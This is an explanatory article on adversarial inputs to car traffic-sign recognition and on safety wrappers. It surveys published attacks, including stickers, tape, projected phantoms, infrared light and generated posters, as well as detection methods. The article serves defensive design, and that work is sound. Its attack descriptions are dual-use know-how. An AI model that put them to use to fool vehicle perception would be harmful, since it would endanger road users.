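# Altered road signs and other adversarial inputs to AI perception: how a safety wrapper should respond

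## Background: how a machine reads a sign, and what a wrapper does

Traffic sign recognition is the part of a car's software that finds road signs in camera images and works out what they mean. It relies on a perception model, a trained model that turns sensor data into statements about the scene, such as "stop sign ahead". Small deliberate changes to a sign, a road surface or an image can make the model get the scene wrong. An input that someone has changed for this purpose is an adversarial input, and a physical sign changed this way is an altered sign. Because nobody can rule such errors out, engineers put a second piece of software, called a wrapper, around the model. The wrapper checks the model's inputs and outputs and decides whether the rest of the car may act on the outputs.

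Sign-reading cameras are now common in cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of these cameras for at least thirteen.

### From camera image to driving decision

A car captures a 25 mph speed-limit sign on a residential street with a camera behind the windshield, usually near the inside mirror, as Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. The software receives each image as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of every pixel. An object detector then marks the regions that probably contain a sign. Some detectors, such as the YOLO family, locate and label objects in one pass, which makes them fast. Others, such as Faster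 R-CNN, first pick out candidate regions and then label them, and they have a reputation for accuracy.

A classifier then labels the sign. It may be part of the detector or a separate model that receives the cropped image of the sign. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in general form. For each image, the classifier produces one number for each class on a fixed list. In most classifiers, these numbers are positive and add up to one. The software then picks the class with the largest number. Suppose the list has four classes, and the numbers for this sign are 0.90 for "speed limit 25", 0.06 for "speed limit 35", 0.03 for "speed limit 45" and 0.01 for "stop". The output is "speed limit 25", with a confidence score of 0.90.

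A car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, so the software seldom has to identify the sign from a single image. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses a German benchmark for its experiments, with 29 or 30 images of each physical sign. A tracking component follows the sign's position, so the software can treat the images as one series and combine its answers for them, for instance by majority vote. When the position jumps, a new series begins.

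Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign-recognition systems also commonly store a sign's type and location once they detect it, and keep the entry until the sign has served its purpose, typically when the car passes it. Ordinary object tracking, by contrast, usually holds a detection for less than three seconds. The system then sends the stored result to the dashboard for the driver to read or, in more automated cars, to the planning software, which sets the speed. The planning software receives a result such as "speed limit 25", but no image of the sign to check it against.

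### Why the classifier always has an answer

The four-class classifier above always picks the class with the highest score, so it labels even a cropped photograph of a hedge as one of the four signs. Because the scores have to add up to one, the top score only shows how far that class is ahead of the others on the list. It does not measure how often the model is right about images of this kind. The score and the model's accuracy may roughly agree on ordinary test images, but there is no reason they should on strange ones.

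Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that a network can be wrong and still give a high score. They searched for images that would score highly on two well-known networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other, AlexNet, on 1.3 million photographs. For the digit network, they repeatedly obtained patterns that no person would take for a digit, with scores of 99.99%. AlexNet was harder to fool with pure static, with a median score of about 22% across its thousand classes, although 45 classes reached 99%. With more regular patterns the median rose to 88%, close to the network's scores for real photographs. A wrapper that checked only the score would have had difficulty telling these patterns from photographs.

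An obvious repair is to add a class for nonsense and train the network to use it. Nguyen and colleagues also tried this with digit networks. The retrained networks learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the researchers still found new ones, even after many rounds.

These networks are more than a decade old and made far more mistakes than current ones, so the percentages do not apply to a car built today. But a system that picks the largest of a fixed set of numbers still returns an answer for every input. The model also computes that number itself, so anything it fails to detect can distort both the number and the answer.

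### Adversarial inputs

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the deliberate deception of trained models back to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The modern form dates from 2013, when two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce deceptive inputs. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, named these inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it name another class. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

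In that paper, Szegedy and colleagues added heavy random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Random disturbance is therefore a poor test of how perception software would handle an attack, and a car that has coped with years of rain, dirt and glare may still misread a sign altered on purpose.

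In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why such small changes can have a large effect. In the simplest classifier, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the image has n values, the average size of a weight is m, and each value can change by at most a tiny amount ε. If every value changes by the full ε and pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by ε × m × n. Because an image has a great many pixels, changes that are invisible individually can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise has much less effect because it pushes some terms up and others down, and these changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they share this weakness because designers build them to behave almost linearly, which makes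 them easier to train.

In their experiments, one network misread 89.4% of altered digits, and its average confidence on these images was 97.6%. Training the network on such images cut the error rate to 17.9%, but its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%.

Besides the linear account, NIST gives another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that predict the label well but play no part in human vision. Better networks have not eliminated the problem. The 2026 paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* makes a general claim about the type of network that has long been standard for images.

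All of these early experiments were digital. The researchers changed the numbers in an image file. In a car, this would require access to the data somewhere between the camera and the model. A physical attack instead changes the scene that the camera records. This is easier because anybody can walk up to a road sign, but harder because, as NIST notes, the effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and light and the limits of the camera. Physical changes also need not be invisible, since a person who sees a few stickers on a stop sign still reads "stop" and suspects nothing. A wrapper should not assume that an adversarial input is sophisticated. NIST records cases outside driving in which attackers got past a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

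Attacks on sign reading cause different errors. A hiding attack stops the model from detecting a sign or object that is there. An appearing attack makes it report one that is not there, and a misreading attack makes it take one sign for another, such as a 25 mph limit for a 45 mph one. The memory in commercial cars makes signs harder to hide but false signs easier to introduce. Wang and colleagues point out that to hide a sign from a system that stores every detection, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection puts it in memory. A false sign likewise needs to be detected only once.

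Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model in full, including its structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between. White-box tests show a designer the worst case, though they may seem unrealistic for a car whose software is secret. They also lead to the adaptive test, in which the attacker knows both the model and the defence and designs the input to defeat both.

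Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an attack built on one model may also work on a different model that the attacker cannot inspect. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it in 2013 between networks with different structures and between networks trained on separate sets of images. Among their digit classifiers, images made to defeat one model caused error rates in another that ranged from 2% to 87%. Transfer also varies between commercial cars, where an attack can work every time on one car model and fail on another.

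### What the wrapper does

Wrappers are older than neural networks in cars. *On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2001) proposed "protective wrappers" for off-the-shelf software, which are extra code that detects errors or suspicious activity and starts a recovery where it can. *Protective wrapping of off-the-shelf components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) discussed the same technique for components whose internals the system's designers cannot change. A bought-in perception model fits this description, because it has no line of code that an engineer could correct to fix one misread sign.

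Two research groups brought the idea to machine learning. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019), from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, introduced the uncertainty wrapper and illustrated it with traffic sign recognition. The wrapper estimates the probability that the model's current output is wrong. The estimate draws on three causes of error that Kläs described in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018): the model may be imperfect, the input may be poor (because of fog or a dirty lens, for example), or the model may be used outside the setting it was tested for, as when a model tested on German signs is used on American roads. These are all causes of accidental error. A sticker placed on a clean German sign in good light may not register under any of them, which is the main reason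 for caution about using such a wrapper as a defence against attack.

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) present a safety wrapper in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*. The wrapper computes several measures of uncertainty from the input and the classifier's output, and blocks outputs that those measures suggest may be wrong. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. The extended version by Khokhar and colleagues explicitly includes adversarial inputs among the things a classifier should be able to reject, along with ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar data.

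A complete wrapper judges whether the current output can be trusted. If not, it withholds the output, a decision called a rejection, and triggers a fallback. The fallback can be as simple as a substitute value. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*. A car follows another and estimates how well the leading car's tyres grip the road. If the estimate is too uncertain, the software assumes the best grip the leading car could have, and hence the hardest braking, and keeps a longer gap.

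The wrapper withholds some of the model's outputs but does not correct them, so it can never raise the number of right answers. It can turn what engineers call a content failure, in which a component delivers a wrong value, into an omission failure, in which it delivers none. This helps because the planning software cannot tell a wrong speed limit from a right one and will act on it, whereas it can detect a missing one, and its designers can decide in advance how it should respond. The wrapper will also withhold some correct outputs and let some wrong ones through. The residual error is the share of all cases in which a wrong output gets through.

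Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the function. Khokhar and colleagues judge that sign recognition can typically tolerate an occasional rejection, provided a correct reading still comes early enough for the car to react. A rejected output from a pedestrian detector would probably mean emergency braking. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a fallback.

This scheme works poorly against hiding attacks. A wrapper can reject a misread or invented sign because the detector has produced an output to reject. When an attack hides a stop sign, the detector reports nothing, just as it would on an empty road. The failure is already an omission, but an unflagged one, and the wrapper can catch it only if some other source of evidence indicates that a sign should be there.

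The possible fallbacks depend on who is driving. In driver assistance (levels 1 and 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International), a person drives or supervises at all times, and the system helps with steering, speed or information. In conditional automation (level 3), the system drives within its operating conditions, which are the places, weather, speeds and road types its makers designed and tested it for, while a person stays ready to take over on request. In driverless operation (levels 4 and 5), the system needs no person to take over and must bring the car to safety itself when it cannot go on.

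A wrapper around a dashboard display can therefore just leave the speed limit blank. At level 3 it can start a handover, the transfer of driving to the person, but there may not be enough time for one if the car is approaching a junction. A driverless car has to fall back on a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action such as a controlled stop, and stopping in the wrong place is itself dangerous.

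## Listing the threats: what altered signs and scenes have been shown to do

Before designing a wrapper, engineers need a list of the attacks it should withstand, usually called a threat list. For road signs, most entries come from published experiments in which researchers altered a sign, a road or the light falling on either, and recorded how a model or a car responded. For each experiment, the engineers note what the researchers changed, which system they tested, under what conditions and how often the change worked. The engineers also note the reply from the system's maker, who may have fixed the weakness or declined to.

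The designer then sorts the entries, first by effect, because hiding attacks are the hardest for a wrapper to catch. The second criterion is visibility to people, which affects how long an altered sign stays up before somebody reports it and whether a driver will notice and correct the car. The third is the access an attacker needs to the sign, the model or the car's electronics, which limits who could carry out the attack. The last is whether the evidence comes from a simulation, from a controlled setting such as a test track where researchers film a real sign but run their own model, or from a product on sale.

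The list should start with crude acts. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that computing an adversarial sticker takes far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over a stop sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down. Wind also blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear shirts printed with road signs. A car has to handle these cases even if nobody attacks it.

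A car that handles a missing stop sign safely is already partly protected against hiding attacks, whatever the technique. This protection may not help against misreading attacks, which give the car a wrong value instead of none. A subtle change may also last longer than a crude one, because road users will probably report a sign with a bag over it, while one with a few stickers may stay up for months.

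### Reading a success rate

Researchers report an attack success rate for most of these experiments, but they count different things. Some count photographs, some video frames, and others whole drives past the sign. Some accept any wrong answer as a success, while others accept only the one the attacker wanted.

An attack's success rate per frame is especially easy to misread, because many commercial cars store a sign after detecting it once. Against such a car, an attack that hides a sign in 85% of frames may fail on every drive, since the car only has to detect the sign in one of the remaining frames. An attack that makes a false sign appear may succeed on every drive even if it works in only 5% of frames.

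### The stop sign with stickers

In the best-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier take it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). Anyone could see the stickers, but the researchers made them look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

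The researchers had built both classifiers and designed their attacks with full knowledge of them. They trained LISA-CNN on 17 kinds of American sign, and it labelled 91% of its ordinary test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, replacing the German stop signs with American ones, and it scored 95.7%.

In the laboratory, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. LISA-CNN labelled all 15 photographs "speed limit 45", which is the source of the often-quoted 100% success rate. With a second design, made to look like graffiti lettering, 10 of the 15 photographs got the intended label and one more got a different wrong label. The paper gives the success rate for that design as 67%, which counts only the intended label, while IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning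 Algorithms* (2017) gives 73%, which counts any wrong label. When the stop sign had stickers similar to the first design, GTSRB-CNN labelled it "speed limit 80" in 12 of 15 photographs.

With the first design, LISA-CNN never gave the wrong label a confidence score above 0.79, and "stop" was usually the runner-up, so a wrapper that withheld every output below 0.80 would have caught all 15 errors. The same rule would have caught only two of the twelve errors on GTSRB-CNN, which gave several of the others a score of 0.99.

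For the drive-by test, the team filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car as they drove towards it on a straight road, from about 250 feet away at no more than 20 mph. They ran the classifiers on every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the stickered sign as a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of these frames, although it had classified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame. The rate for GTSRB-CNN was 87.5%.

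In all these tests, however, a person had cropped each image to the sign before the classifier received it. When the researchers cropped the images partly at random instead, the rate of the intended misreading fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave some wrong label in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN did so in 100%.

### Did it fool a detector?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that no application uses cropped pictures of signs, because a car first has to find the sign in a wide view of the street. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues thought the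 result was too clear to need significance tests.

They suggested several reasons. A detector draws its box around a sign imprecisely, so the stickers keep shifting position within the box. It also uses more pixels than the small classifiers did and takes in some of the sign's surroundings. Careful cropping of the classifiers' images had removed most of the effects of distance and angle that were supposed to make a physical attack difficult.

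However, the experiment tested only whether the attack transferred. Eykholt's team had designed the stickers to fool two small classifiers, so the stickers' failure against two detectors does not show whether stickers designed for a detector would also fail. Lu and colleagues said only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed posters and stickers to stop the object detector YOLO v2 from reporting a stop sign at all. The stickers hid the sign in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign hid it in 85.6% and 72.5%, respectively. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to design it, in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor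 frames. In a preliminary test, the researchers also made stickers that YOLO v2 reported as a stop sign.

Physical changes can fool a detector, but they may not hide a sign from a moving car for its whole approach. The outdoor stickers failed in more than a third of the frames, which is enough for a system that remembers detections to register the sign. Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated the effect at distances of up to 30 feet, which a car travelling at 25 mph covers in less than a second. If the car has already detected the sign from farther away, the attack comes too late. The team left open the question of moving vehicles, which Wang and colleagues later studied with commercial cars.

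The two classifiers from 2017, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, remained in use for years. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) criticises the field for repeating the same models and test settings, and notes that researchers usually demonstrate even new methods on these two. Many papers reporting high success rates on them are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and a threat list might group those papers under a single entry.

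### Tests on products, 2019 to 2020

Three teams soon tested physical changes against cars and driver aids that people could buy. Those products are now old, so the results are weak evidence about any car on sale today. The results stay on the list because each shows a type of failure that a new system could repeat.

The earliest of the three, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), reports work on Tesla's driver-assistance system. The team put stickers on the road surface, which made the software misjudge the lane and steer the car into oncoming traffic's lane. They also switched on the automatic wipers by showing the camera an altered image. Tesla pointed out that the team had shown the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, which no driver would encounter.

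Tesla called the lane result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over with the steering wheel or brakes at any time and should always be ready to do so. In its reply, Tesla mentioned no change to the lane software, in effect assigning the wrapper's job to the driver. That is a fair description of driver assistance if the driver reacts before the car crosses the line, but it fails for a level 3 system, where the person need not watch the road. Rejecting a suspect reading is also harder for lanes than for signs, because a car can go without a speed-limit reading for a while, but a lane-keeping system needs its lane estimate to steer.

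The same report describes steering a Tesla with a wireless gamepad. This was not an attack on perception, because the team had first broken into the car's computers. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018.

McAfee, a computer-security company, published the most famous speed-limit case in February 2020, after 18 months of work. Its researchers began with stickers designed to defeat their own webcam-based classifier. They then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read signs with a camera system made by Mobileye. The cars misread a 35 mph sign almost immediately. The researchers kept reducing the number of stickers, and in the end one short strip of black tape was enough to make the display show 85. Many people who looked at the taped sign did not notice the alteration.

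The error could also affect the car's speed. These Teslas had a cruise-control function that could set the car's speed to the limit the camera had read. In a test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. According to McAfee, this seemed to happen only with the first version of the function, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way.

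McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019. Both thanked the researchers but announced no plans to change the existing system. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding using a piece of tape* reported that Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye replied that a person could also have misread the sign and that it had not designed the camera for full autonomy. Fortune (2020) noted that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye systems in 2016. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and could not reproduce the error, but it called this testing very limited. Many Teslas on the road still had the older camera.

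Mobileye's point about human readers has some merit. The final version of the attack kept nothing of the computed pattern, and the tape was closer to ordinary vandalism. That makes the case more useful to a wrapper designer, because damage or dirt might have the same effect. A defence that only checks for traces of a computed pattern would have nothing to detect in a piece of tape. The size of the error is a more promising clue, because a map or the behaviour of other traffic can expose a jump from 35 to 85 mph.

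Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems) that an attacker can use "phantoms" instead of physical objects. Phantoms are flat images of a sign, a person or a car, shown by a projector or on a digital screen. They tested two generations of Tesla's Autopilot hardware in a Model X, and the Mobileye 630, a driver aid that issues warnings.

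The early tests took place at night, when a projection is easy to see. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes how researchers projected human figures onto the road and signs onto trees and other surfaces. The Tesla stopped for a projected pedestrian, and the Mobileye device reported a false speed limit. When the researchers then inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road.

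Nassi and colleagues kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email from early May to October. They argue that phantoms fool the models because the models never learned to tell a real object from a picture of one, not because of an error in the code. They also suspect that Tesla, for safety, let the car brake for objects the camera detected even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. If so, Tesla faced a tradeoff, because a car that waits for radar to confirm a pedestrian will ignore phantoms but may also brake late for some real people.

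Phantoms require less of the attacker than the other attacks. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model and, with a hacked billboard, doesn't have to visit the site. The image also leaves no physical trace when it disappears.

### Less visible attacks, 2025 and 2026

People could usually see the changes made in older attacks, and the attacks often failed against models the attacker had not studied. Much recent work tries to remove one or both of these weaknesses.

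Researchers still test printed stickers. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues argue that a sticker over a sign's numbers or arrows is bound to attract attention, since drivers look there first. They changed only the sign's edge and matched the colour and texture to the sign. Their best success rate was 90%, and they confirmed the effect with printed samples photographed from various distances and angles. The targets were four sign classifiers, so the objection Lu and colleagues raised in 2017 also applies here, and the results don't show that a car would misread such a sign.

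#### Patterns that look ordinary

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an appearing attack. It uses a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce posters that resemble a logo or street art but that a detector reports as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit. The attacker never has to touch a real sign, because the picture could appear on a billboard, the back of a van or somebody's clothes.

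In outdoor tests at up to 30 metres, the posters worked in 83.3% of video frames overall. The false speed limit worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sun but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues point out that even the lower rate could be enough to fool a car every time, because commercial systems store what they have detected.

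The false stop sign fooled other detectors much more often than an older attack did. The researchers designed it against one detector, YOLO v5, and tried it on six others. Its success rate ranged from 64% to 100%. In a simulated comparison, the older attack, which also makes a detector see an object that isn't there, worked in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was made for, but in no more than about 20% on any of the seven others.

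The researchers then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, and cleared the system's memory between passes. One car could not read stop signs, so they used the false speed limit and, on one of the cars, a false children-crossing sign. The false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen in 97% of passes. They withheld the brand names for responsible disclosure.

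This is strong evidence that both cars misread the posters, but it doesn't show that either would have braked, because the experimenter only watched the display. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. The older attacks never stopped it, mainly because the detector picked them up too late to affect the car's decision.

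The posters were also more conspicuous than the idea suggests. The attack depends on people not recognising a sign, and in a user study of 121 people, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. That was still a clear improvement on the 12% to 18% for older methods that people also failed to recognise as signs.

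#### Infrared and pulsed light

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a paper for the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected an infrared pattern onto real signs with equipment costing less than $50. The signs looked normal to passers-by because people can't see near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Many camera sensors do respond to it. A filter can block it, but many car makers leave the filter out because it costs money and makes the camera worse in the dark.

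The researchers tried to make the model misread signs, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit, and to hide signs from detectors. With a stationary camera, the success rate was 100% indoors for every type of error, and between 80% and 100% in a car park. They then drove past the sign with a camera at the car's rear-view mirror. At 10 km/h, the attack worked in 80% to 99% of frames, depending on the type of error, and at 30 km/h in 84% to 98%. For safety reasons, they did not drive faster.

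Daylight weakens the attack. In simulations with a classifier for German signs, the researchers could get a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit sign in 76% of cases in near darkness, but in only about 1% when the light level was 5,000 lux. Their outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured roughly 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. The two teams may not have measured in the same way, but the gap is large. The attack looks like a threat at dusk, at night or in deep shade, which is also when a camera benefits most from having no infrared filter.

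Zimmer and colleagues used only openly available models and tested no manufacturer's system. They again used LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, along with larger and more recent models, and patterns made for one model often worked on another. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi, and proposed a method for detecting the patterns. A designer can largely determine whether a car is vulnerable without an experiment, by checking whether its camera has an infrared filter.

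Attackers can also use light to exploit the way a camera forms an image. The sensor collects light for a short time for each picture, so rapid pulses can combine into a pattern that people do not see. Zimmer and colleagues list several earlier attacks of this kind that use modulated lighting or lasers. Researchers have since proposed a near-infrared version that an attacker could trigger remotely, with a pattern that could change from moment to moment. An inspector who examined the sign afterwards would find no alteration, so that finding should not close the investigation of a strange reading.

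### Surveillance cameras and medical AI

In August 2026, at the hacking conference Def Con in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a loud, computer-generated adversarial pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock. The company's products read number plates and identify vehicles by make, colour and other features. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell It Was A Car*, the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car.

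The case is interesting because the camera was a commercial product, but the evidence is limited to a single public test and the researcher's own account. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests beforehand, so the attack took extensive preparation. He was trying to avoid surveillance, and the result does not show that a following car's collision-avoidance system would miss the Yaris. Hiding a vehicle from such a system would be much more dangerous than hiding a sign, so the designer can list this case as a reason to test for it.

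Some adversarial inputs need no physical object. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* mentions a March 2019 study in which researchers fooled medical AI systems into giving wrong diagnoses. A hospital's threat list would cover who can alter a patient's files. A car's list has a similar entry for the connection between its camera and its computer.

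### Has anyone done this on a public road?

None of the works above documents a malicious use of an altered sign, road marking or projected image on a public road. Researchers carried out the demonstrations, and Fortune reported that nobody was hurt in McAfee's tests. McAfee thought an attacker could feasibly cause harm this way but called its own work "highly academic at this time". In 2019, Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report, but this is a manufacturer's statement about its own cars and is now seven years old.

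The lack of documented cases should lower a designer's estimate of how common such attacks are, but perhaps not by much, because a successful attack looks the same as an ordinary misreading from the outside. Phantoms and infrared light leave no trace once they are switched off. Even a taped sign would be hard to identify as the cause of an incident if the car had stored only "speed limit 85" and not the image. A wrapper that saves the image whenever it rejects an output, or whenever a reading conflicts with other evidence, would at least give investigators something to examine.

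For now, the threat list can record each case as demonstrated, with no known misuse. Grouped by effect, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Effect | Visible to people? | Access needed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or fallen sign (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*) | Hiding | Yes, obvious | The sign | Everyday occurrence |
| Stop sign with stickers or poster, 2018 (Eykholt and colleagues) | Hiding | Yes, resembles graffiti or a worn sign | The sign; full knowledge of one detector | Laboratory and outdoor video, research models |
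| Patterned car, 2026 (Carscoops) | Hiding | Yes, very conspicuous | The attacker's own car; many trials beforehand | Production camera, one test |
| Infrared light, 2026 (Zimmer and colleagues) | Hiding and misreading | No | A place near the sign; a model's scores, or transfer | Simulation and controlled outdoor drives, research models |
| Stop sign with stickers, 2017 (Eykholt and colleagues) | Misreading | Yes, resembles graffiti | The sign; full knowledge of the classifier | Laboratory and drive-by video, research models |
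| Road stickers, 2019 (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | Misreading of the lane | Yes | The road surface | Production car |
| Taped speed limit, 2020 (McAfee) | Misreading | Yes, but easy to overlook | The sign | Production cars from 2016 |
| Patches at the sign's edge, 2025 (Ji and colleagues) | Misreading | Barely | The sign; a model to design against | Simulation and printed samples, research models |
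| Phantoms, 2020 (Nassi and colleagues) | Appearing | Yes, but sometimes only for a fraction of a second | A projector or digital billboard; no knowledge of the model | Production car and driver aid |
| Posters resembling logos or street art, 2025 (Ma and colleagues) | Appearing | Yes, but few people take them for a sign | Any surface in view of the road; a model to design against | Two production cars (display only); braking in simulation |
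| Medical AI, 2019 (MIT Technology Review) | Wrong diagnosis | No physical change | The data | Research study |

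## Detecting an altered input, and why it is hard

The wrapper receives only an image and the model's answer, and must decide from these whether to trust the answer. The most direct approach is a detector, a program that judges whether somebody has altered the input, so that the wrapper can reject altered ones. Detectors often catch the attacks their designers tried, but they also flag harmless signs, and attackers who know how a detector works have usually evaded it. Other researchers have therefore tried to make the model itself harder to fool, and can sometimes prove that they have succeeded against stickers of limited size.

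### What detectors check

Some detectors check the image for unusual statistics. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and a computed pattern can disturb such regularities even when people can't see it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. Several used statistical tests, and three used a second neural network trained on ordinary and adversarial images to tell the two apart.

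Other detectors monitor activity inside the network. An altered stop sign may make the model answer "speed limit 45", but the numbers its inner layers compute may not resemble those for real 45 mph signs. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, which compares the activity of neurons near the network's output with their activity during training.

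A detector can also change the image slightly and run the model again. The model should give the same answer for a genuine sign after a little blurring or with a small part covered, while an adversarial pattern may stop working. Two of the ten detectors in the 2017 study blurred or randomised the input. A later one, Minority Reports, covers each part of the image in turn and raises an alarm if the answers differ.

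The remaining methods measure how far an input is from the training data. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeML II, which collects a batch of images that the classifier has given the same label and compares their pixel values with those of the training images for that label. If the two sets are similar, the system accepts the classifier's answer. If they differ a little, it collects more images, and if they differ greatly, it asks the driver to decide. The designers acknowledge that there may not be time for this.

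SafeML II evaluates images in batches, so it is poorly suited to catching a single altered sign. Its designers used batches of 15 in their sign experiment. In a synthetic test of driving behaviour, Farhad and colleagues, who developed the method further, needed 120 or 140 samples for a trustworthy result, depending on the calculation. If signs required as many samples, a car that took about 30 images of each sign would have to pass at least four signs before the monitor could evaluate any of them. The method seems more useful for lasting problems, such as a dirty lens or a country with unfamiliar signs.

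The model's confidence score is the easiest clue to check, but it can be high for a wrong answer, as it was in the sticker experiment by Eykholt's team. More careful estimates of uncertainty help with ordinary errors, but they may also miss an input designed to produce a confident wrong answer.

### Ordinary wear and deliberate damage

Real signs fade, get dirty and collect stickers, so many look unusual without being dangerous. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) trained 11 classifiers on German signs and tested them on images with realistic stickers added. Up to five randomly placed stickers, covering as much as 20% of the sign, hardly reduced accuracy. When a program chose the stickers and positions to cause as much error as possible, accuracy fell much further, for some signs almost to zero.

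The stickers came from the same collection in both cases. A detector that only checks for odd-looking material on a sign would therefore have trouble telling the harmless signs from the dangerous ones. If it flags both, the wrapper will reject many signs that the model reads correctly. The result also means that an error rate measured on naturally worn signs may greatly underestimate the rate on deliberately altered signs.

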